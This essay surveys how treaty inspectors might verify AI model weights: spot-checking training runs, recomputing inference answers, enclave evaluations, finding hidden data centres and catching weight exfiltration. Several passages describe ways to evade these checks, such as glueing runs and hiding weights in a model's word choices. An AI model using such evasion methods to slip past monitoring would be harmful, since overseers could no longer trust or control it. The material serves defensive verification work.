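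Researchers have also tried to recognise a model from its answers alone. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested specially designed prompts on five base models and about 700 suspect models, and reported better results than earlier methods. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that tracing a model's ancestry from its answers remains difficult, while methods with access to the weights are reliable. Inspectors would therefore want the weights of the suspect model and its possible ancestor in one place, which owners will be reluctant to allow.

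Weight fingerprints don't link a distilled model to its teacher, and Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. To check a distilled model's origin or any declared figure for training compute, inspectors need evidence about the training itself.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, but inspectors can check a sample. The developer saves checkpoints as it trains, along with the data used between them, and registers a hash of each one. After the hashes are registered, inspectors randomly choose some of the segments between checkpoints. A computer loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

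If a developer faked a share s of the segments and inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a tenth of a run's segments are faked, 44 checks give a 99% chance of catching at least one. For a run of 10,000 segments that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, those checks take about 5.3 × 10²³ operations, or a month's work for roughly 200 chips at the speed used earlier. The checkpoints also need a lot of storage. Each one holds the weights and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes, and 10,000 of them take 120 petabytes.

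Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this kind of check on 2,700 training runs, some honest and some with faked records, poisoned labels or tampered updates. Their system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. A second layer compared statistics from the submitted run with those from a run the verifier had trained itself, but it missed fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics. The full check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, and the second layer accounted for most of that. Most of the system's usefulness came from the spot checks, which took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

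The networks had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so even the largest was about two million times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. A 4.4% error rate would also be too high for accusing a government of cheating, though inspectors could sample more segments after a failed check. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by drawing samples after each pass through the data and deleting the other checkpoints. But the formula above assumes that the developer doesn't learn which segments will be checked until the whole run is recorded, so a treaty might have to choose between reducing storage this way and keeping the full guarantee.

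Two computers may get different results from the same training run even if no one is cheating. Chips round off numbers as they add them, and *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different hardware, or even different scheduling on the same hardware, can change the result slightly. These differences add up over a long run, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can try to exploit. *OVIG* (2026) finds exact replay difficult in training systems optimised for speed, and says that cryptographic proofs of training still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

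Sampling also misses some fakes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes "glueing", in which a developer joins pieces of different real runs. Only the segment at the join is fake, and an inspector who checks 44 of 10,000 segments has a 0.44% chance of picking it. The paper proposes running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the size of the weights. A developer could also submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data, so inspectors would have to examine the code as well.

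Under a compute threshold, developers would be most tempted to leave the beginning of training out of their declarations. A developer could secretly train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, continue for another 9 × 10²⁵, and declare only the second part, which would pass inspection. Baker and colleagues discuss a good defence, which is to make the starting weights verifiably random. If inspectors contribute to the random numbers, the developer can't begin from a model it has already trained. Baker and colleagues would also like to randomise the order of the training data, but that doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. These methods also don't help with models trained before the treaty, unless their developers happened to keep the necessary records.

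### Which model is a data centre running?

An owner might submit a harmless model for testing and run a different one. Similar mismatches already happen by accident. When Moonshot AI compared companies hosting its Kimi K2 model, some of the hosted versions matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used tools.

Inspectors can check a declaration by recomputing a sample of answers. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and then picks one using random numbers. If the operator records the seed that generated those numbers, the choice becomes almost predictable. Inspectors feed the question and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the declared model and see whether it would have picked the same tokens.

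In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. Their method could distinguish a model from its 4-bit quantised version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It adds no overhead for the operator, and checking an answer takes less chip time than writing it because the chips can process all its tokens at once. The method was less sensitive when the operator and the checker used different chips, since honest results then varied more. The main tests used models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters.

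Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the remaining mismatches are avoidable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same chip type, software, weights, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together. A few models with a particular kind of compressed weights were exceptions. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a government could check a rival's answers without buying or trusting the rival's chips. The program works for Nvidia hardware, and Cankaya validated it on a 4-billion-parameter model.

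As with training segments, checking a small sample is enough. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its answers, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, almost regardless of how many answers it gave in total. At 6,000 tokens each, recomputing those exchanges with a trillion-parameter model takes 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 11 hours for one chip at the usual speed. Simulating the rounding on ordinary processors would be much slower.

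A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove mathematically that a declared model wrote an answer without showing anyone the weights, but it needs far more computing power than recomputation. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for an earlier step. In a third approach, the chip signs a statement of which model it ran. Ansari thinks regulators could require this within two or three years, but found that Google and Amazon did not offer it through their main AI services and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it.

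Recomputing a model's answers checks only the answers in the operator's log, so an operator could run a second model and leave its answers out. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything passing through a data centre's external cables. Inspectors receive only the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal sent to inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive nothing else. Nobody has yet tested the design in hardware. It also depends on physical monitoring to rule out other connections, which is part of the harder problem of finding what owners did not declare.

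Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is building the system, so its optimism deserves some caution. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding trial, in which an independent team chooses its own attacks and the results are published even if the attacks succeed. Checking a rack is still much easier than checking a cluster of 100,000 chips owned by a government that is trying to cheat.

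### Testing a model that its owner won't hand over

The test scores in a declaration need checking too. The testers don't want to show the owner their questions, because the owner could train the model on them, and the owner doesn't want to give the testers the model's weights.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried to solve this problem with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The chip uses a secret built in by its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software running inside. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. The owner then sends in the weights, the testers send in their questions, and the enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down. The enclave could also hash the weights, so a treaty body would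 know that the tested file was the declared one.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed-weight model from Google, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A US research institute, AVERI, tested it with questions that no model had been exposed to. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions on harmful content, so one government body has now tested a foreign company's closed model without either side revealing its secrets. The researchers cite an overhead of less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

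These trust arrangements would suit rival states much less well. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its service checked the chip's signature. AVERI also accepted that some of Google's code could not be inspected. In a test involving China and the United States, Chinese officials would have to trust American chips from companies subject to American law, and US officials would face the same problem with Chinese chips. A larger model would also need many chips working together, which the pilot did not attempt.

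*If you can't trust, then verify* notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms control talks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system meant to work without one. The heavy computing would take place in a facility with no outside connections, and each side would rely on its own simple devices to compute hashes and control what information leaves.

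Opinions differ on how soon such a facility could exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, says a data centre that both sides have verified, together with monitoring hardware elsewhere, is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". IFP, a US think tank, has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre, which would test how feasible this is.

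### What chemical inspectors may see

Chemical companies had similar worries about inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is as legally binding as the main text, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The annex allows the OPCW to require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. An agreement for each facility specifies which areas inspectors may enter and how confidential material is stored on site. According to NACWC, inspectors can ask questions, examine records and request photographs, while their escorts watch and can ask for copies of what the inspectors collect.

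In a challenge inspection, the inspected state can also use managed access, which lets it cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. Logging off computers would defeat an inspection of model weights. But the limit on chemical analysis is a good template for AI inspections, because inspectors learn the one fact they need and nothing else about the sample.

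The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW also planned for leaks by drawing up a system for classifying information, procedures for handling breaches and plans for a commission to settle disputes. IAI, an Italian research institute, warned that a "need to know" rule would probably be ineffective without practical ways to reduce the risk of leaks.

That warning applies even more strongly to weights. An inspector who leaks a weight file spreads the very item the treaty controls, and no disputes commission can get it back, whereas leaking a chemical company's manufacturing process exposes a trade secret without giving anyone sarin. A treaty on weights would have to make leaks physically difficult as well as forbidden.

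The size of model weights makes them hard to smuggle out through inspections. If a facility let only 10 megabytes of results leave after each inspection, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take 100,000 inspections. But a training recipe might fit into a couple of megabytes, and an inspector could memorise its main idea. Checks on training therefore put the owner's methods at more risk than its weights.

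The facility could limit this by reporting only whether each sampled segment passed, which for 44 segments is 44 bits. But inspectors who never see the code can't check it for tricks themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest having an AI model examine the code inside the facility, though both sides would then have to trust that model's results. A treaty could reasonably begin with hashes, test scores and recomputed answers, none of which requires the owner to reveal its training methods. It could add checks on training once the facility had a record of keeping secrets.

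The United States and China matter most here, and China is less prepared for this work. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China has essentially no research community focused on treaty verification. Joint trials could help to build one, and they could start with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. American and Chinese inspectors could hash it, fine-tune it, hide it among other files and try to fool each other about which version a server was running. A leak would do no harm, because the weights are already public.

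## Could inspectors find weights that were never declared?

Inspectors also need to know whether the owner has declared all of its listed weights. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of undeclared uranium, but a stored weight file leaves no traces. Inspectors looking for undeclared weights would have to rely on indirect signs that someone had trained, run or moved the model.

### Why a search for files would fail

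The trillion-parameter, one-terabyte model in the earlier examples fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The card gives off no radiation or chemical residue, and it uses no power in storage. If the owner has encrypted the file, an inspector who finds the card can't tell it from any other encrypted card without the key.

Random searches would hardly help. Suppose a country has 100 million storage drives and inspectors examine 10,000 of them a year. If one drive holds an unencrypted copy of a listed model, the chance of finding it in a year is

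10,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01%.

Baker and colleagues recommend tracking AI chips instead of data or algorithms, because chips take up more space and have few other uses.

### How many chips does a hidden model need?

To run the model, its owner has to load the whole terabyte into chip memory. Six chips with 192 gigabytes each provide 1,152 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. At a kilowatt per chip, they draw 6 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

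At the chip speed used earlier, and two operations per parameter for each token, the six chips can produce at most

6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 3,000 tokens a second.

That is enough for 60 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The table compares this with other ways of using the same model.

| Use | Tokens per second | Minimum chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a copy | None | None | None |
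| 60 agents | 3,000 | 6 | 6 kilowatts |
| 10,000 agents | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 100 million people, 20,000 tokens a day each | 23 million | 46,000 | 46 megawatts |

Real services usually need several times as many chips, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But a model that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token needs far fewer chips for the larger services, though it still needs six chips to hold one copy.

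A service for 100 million people would be very hard to hide, because its users would know it existed and its data centres would probably be large enough for satellites to find. A site running 10,000 agents is a borderline case, since at one megawatt it could pass for an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would have almost no chance of noticing six chips in an office building.

Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They accept that this leaves a gap, because a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

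### Signs of an undeclared model

A model must be trained before its weights can be hidden, so inspectors can look for undeclared training. A data centre with 20,000 chips can perform about 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If it declares only 1.2 × 10²⁶, inspectors can ask what happened to the other 3.6 × 10²⁵. Material balance fails for weights but works for computing time, because each hour of a chip's time can be used only once.

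Power meters could help confirm how much computing the chips had done. However, if the estimate is accurate only to within 5%, about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations could go unnoticed. A trillion-parameter model could write nearly 4 trillion tokens with that much computing. Accounting for computing time can therefore expose a secret frontier training run much more easily than modest use of a secret model. It can't reveal how many copies of a model exist, or whether someone kept one from before the treaty.

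*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every public model to a training run that monitoring hardware has verified. If they all match, a large unverified run is less likely, because its owner would probably want to release the result. This reasoning is weaker for armies than for companies. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its armed forces and security services. The hardware also provides no information about data centres where it isn't installed.

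Inspectors could look for those data centres by their chips and electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres separate from other heavy users of computing power, because sharing a site with them would make the power readings meaningless. It also recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where governments are likely to resist inspections.

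A state might instead build a data centre somewhere unusual, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether heat, sound or images would reveal one there. It is also unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience of building underwater, so a state trying to avoid satellites could create new witnesses. All of these detection methods find places where a model could run, but inspectors would still have to establish which weights were there.

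An online service sometimes gives better evidence of that. But identifying a model from its answers alone, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) calls "black-box" fingerprinting, can look more reliable than it is. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise related models by comparing how many tokens different services counted in the same prompts. The test worked perfectly during development. On new cases, it gave a result for only half, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

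A match could justify an inspection, but the absence of a match would prove little. Many models are also used without a public service that inspectors could test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release. Outsiders knew about it because Anthropic described it in a risk report. A government could keep a similar model for its own hackers without disclosing it.

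Employees might speak up. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret training run, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only five people know about a hidden copy, the chance that one of them reports it is about 5%. These figures are illustrative, since a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. To improve the odds, Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, rewards, and anonymous reporting. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed to develop a model, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

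Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, and spies might likewise intercept messages about a hidden model or recruit someone who uses it. This is probably the best chance of finding a small stash of weights, but it depends on luck. Other parties may also distrust evidence from a rival's spies, especially if the agency won't say how they got it.

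### Copies the owner doesn't know about

An owner can honestly declare every copy it knows about and still leave out a stolen one. Even a government that wants to find every copy can miss some, as Switzerland did with the Tinner files. Verification of model weights therefore depends partly on laboratory security, because a state that steals a listed model has a copy that nobody has declared, without needing the large training run that inspectors are most likely to notice.

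*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), sets out five security levels, which describe the attackers a laboratory could probably keep out. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attacks that the laboratory can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
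| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no specific target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

No frontier laboratory appears to have reached the security levels meant to withstand attacks by states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, as saying this was "well below what you need" against a country such as China.

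*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic's own August risk report supports the main point. In it, the company said that its safeguards did not cover state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

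Rosen told the newspaper that better protection would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. The Institute for Security and Technology's Security Level 5 Taskforce is working on a standard for the highest security level that is also meant to preserve productivity. Some of the measures take years to prepare because they affect the design of buildings and hardware.

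A treaty could help by requiring every party's laboratories to meet the same security standard, so that none would fall behind a less careful rival. It could also require owners to report suspected thefts within a few days. Stricter security would leave fewer copies to track, but fewer employees would know where they were. A government that wanted to cheat could use the treaty's security rules to keep potential whistleblowers from learning where copies were.

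### Catching weights on their way out

A laboratory can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold its weights, and investigate unusual traffic. It can't block all outgoing data, because a service has to send answers to its users. A thief who controls a server could hide small pieces of the weights in those answers by choosing particular words where several would do.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against thieves who smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. The defence recomputes the answers on a trusted computer, as inspectors could do for a declared model. This check has to tolerate rounding differences, so a thief can still hide some data. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the researchers estimate that the check would lengthen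 a theft from roughly one day to more than 200 days.

A company might accept such a slow leak, since it may have a better model by the time the thief has a complete copy. The leak matters more for a treaty on dangerous abilities, because an outdated model keeps its abilities.

A patient thief can also keep the number of suspicious words low. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) counters this by adding up weak evidence from many answers. Its alarm had at most a 1% chance of ever going off by mistake, provided that normal traffic didn't change. When the thief couldn't predict the server's random choices, the alarm went off after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model.

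A thief who could predict those choices did better. On one of the four models, the alarm missed a leak of about 0.03 bits per token throughout a test of 250 answers. At that rate, a terabyte takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 0.03 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

The service for 100 million people in the earlier table would need more than four months to write that many, even if the thief controlled every server. The largest model in the tests had 32 billion parameters, so the results may differ for frontier models.

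Neither method would catch an employee who carries a drive out of the building. They also help only an owner who wants to know about leaks. A government that is hiding its own model can copy the weights inside its own network and ignore any alarm.

### Is incomplete verification worth having?

A sceptic can argue that a list of weights would restrict only honest states. Each party would have to give up or expose its best models, while a rival could keep a hidden copy. Loading that copy into a large declared data centre would take only minutes, so the rival could run it at scale on the day it left the treaty. A state with low-enriched uranium would still have to enrich it further to make a bomb, which gives others some time to react.

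The sceptic's view has some historical support. The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Syria, a more mixed case, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed or destroyed. But the OPCW never accepted that the declaration was complete, and UN and OPCW investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017. The declaration greatly reduced Syria's chemical weapons stockpile but did not eliminate it.

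Defenders of partial verification can argue that no arms treaty can be verified perfectly. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that verification was effective if it revealed militarily significant violations in time to respond. By that standard, inspectors can miss some files as long as they make cheating too risky to be worth trying, or catch it before it matters.

How much risk is enough depends on the penalty. Suppose that being caught would cost a state ten times what it would gain from cheating successfully. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating loses on average when

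10 × p > 1 − p,

which means any chance above about 9%. The 95% chance of exposing a training run with 300 participants is far higher than that. For a hidden copy that five people know about, the chance is only 5%, so the penalty would have to be about 19 times the gain. Deterrence could therefore work quite well against secret training and badly against keeping a spare copy. It would also fail if a government believed that one model could give it a decisive advantage, since no realistic penalty would outweigh that.

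Inspectors would rarely have clear proof. An unexplained gap in chip records might come from cheating or from a broken meter. Baker and colleagues propose responding in steps, first asking for clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In an emergency, the parties could demand that the suspected state switch off some of its data centres while inspectors investigate. Responding in steps would avoid accusing a government over every anomaly, but the later steps need that government's cooperation.

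The defenders have the better argument about harm that needs many chips, because a hidden copy is of limited use to a state that can't run it widely without being noticed. The sceptic is mostly right about harm that needs only one server. A list could still make it illegal to hold or pass on undeclared weights, giving governments grounds to act when they found any, but it couldn't assure anyone that no hidden copies existed.

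### What an agreement on chips would add

A limit on chips would reduce what a state could do with hidden weights, including on the day it left the treaty. It would also be less intrusive to check. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors checking only a cap on computing power don't need to know what the chips are doing, so they never have to see a model or its training data. They need to confirm the declared clusters and look for undeclared ones.

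To look for undeclared weights, inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This could work even if a state scattered its chips over many small sites. The main difficulty is with chips sold before the agreement, because inspectors would have to find out afterwards who owns them and where they are.

The tracking would also have to be accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If inspectors lost track of 1% of 2 million chips, the missing 20,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three months at the speed assumed earlier, or hold more than 3,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Losing track of just one chip in 300,000 would leave enough missing chips to hold one copy.

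Security features inside the chips might narrow that gap. An owner could encrypt a listed model so that only approved chips could decrypt and run it, and those chips could log its use. Baker and colleagues think this might allow inspectors to confirm that a model stayed contained even in small-scale use. But current chips are probably not secure enough against a government that has them in its own laboratories, and the parties might have to replace many of them. Encryption also wouldn't protect a copy somebody had saved beforehand.

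Any limit would become less effective as chips became cheaper and methods improved. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. For an ability such as finding software flaws, preparing defences could mean fixing the most important systems while only a few declared data centres can run the model at scale.
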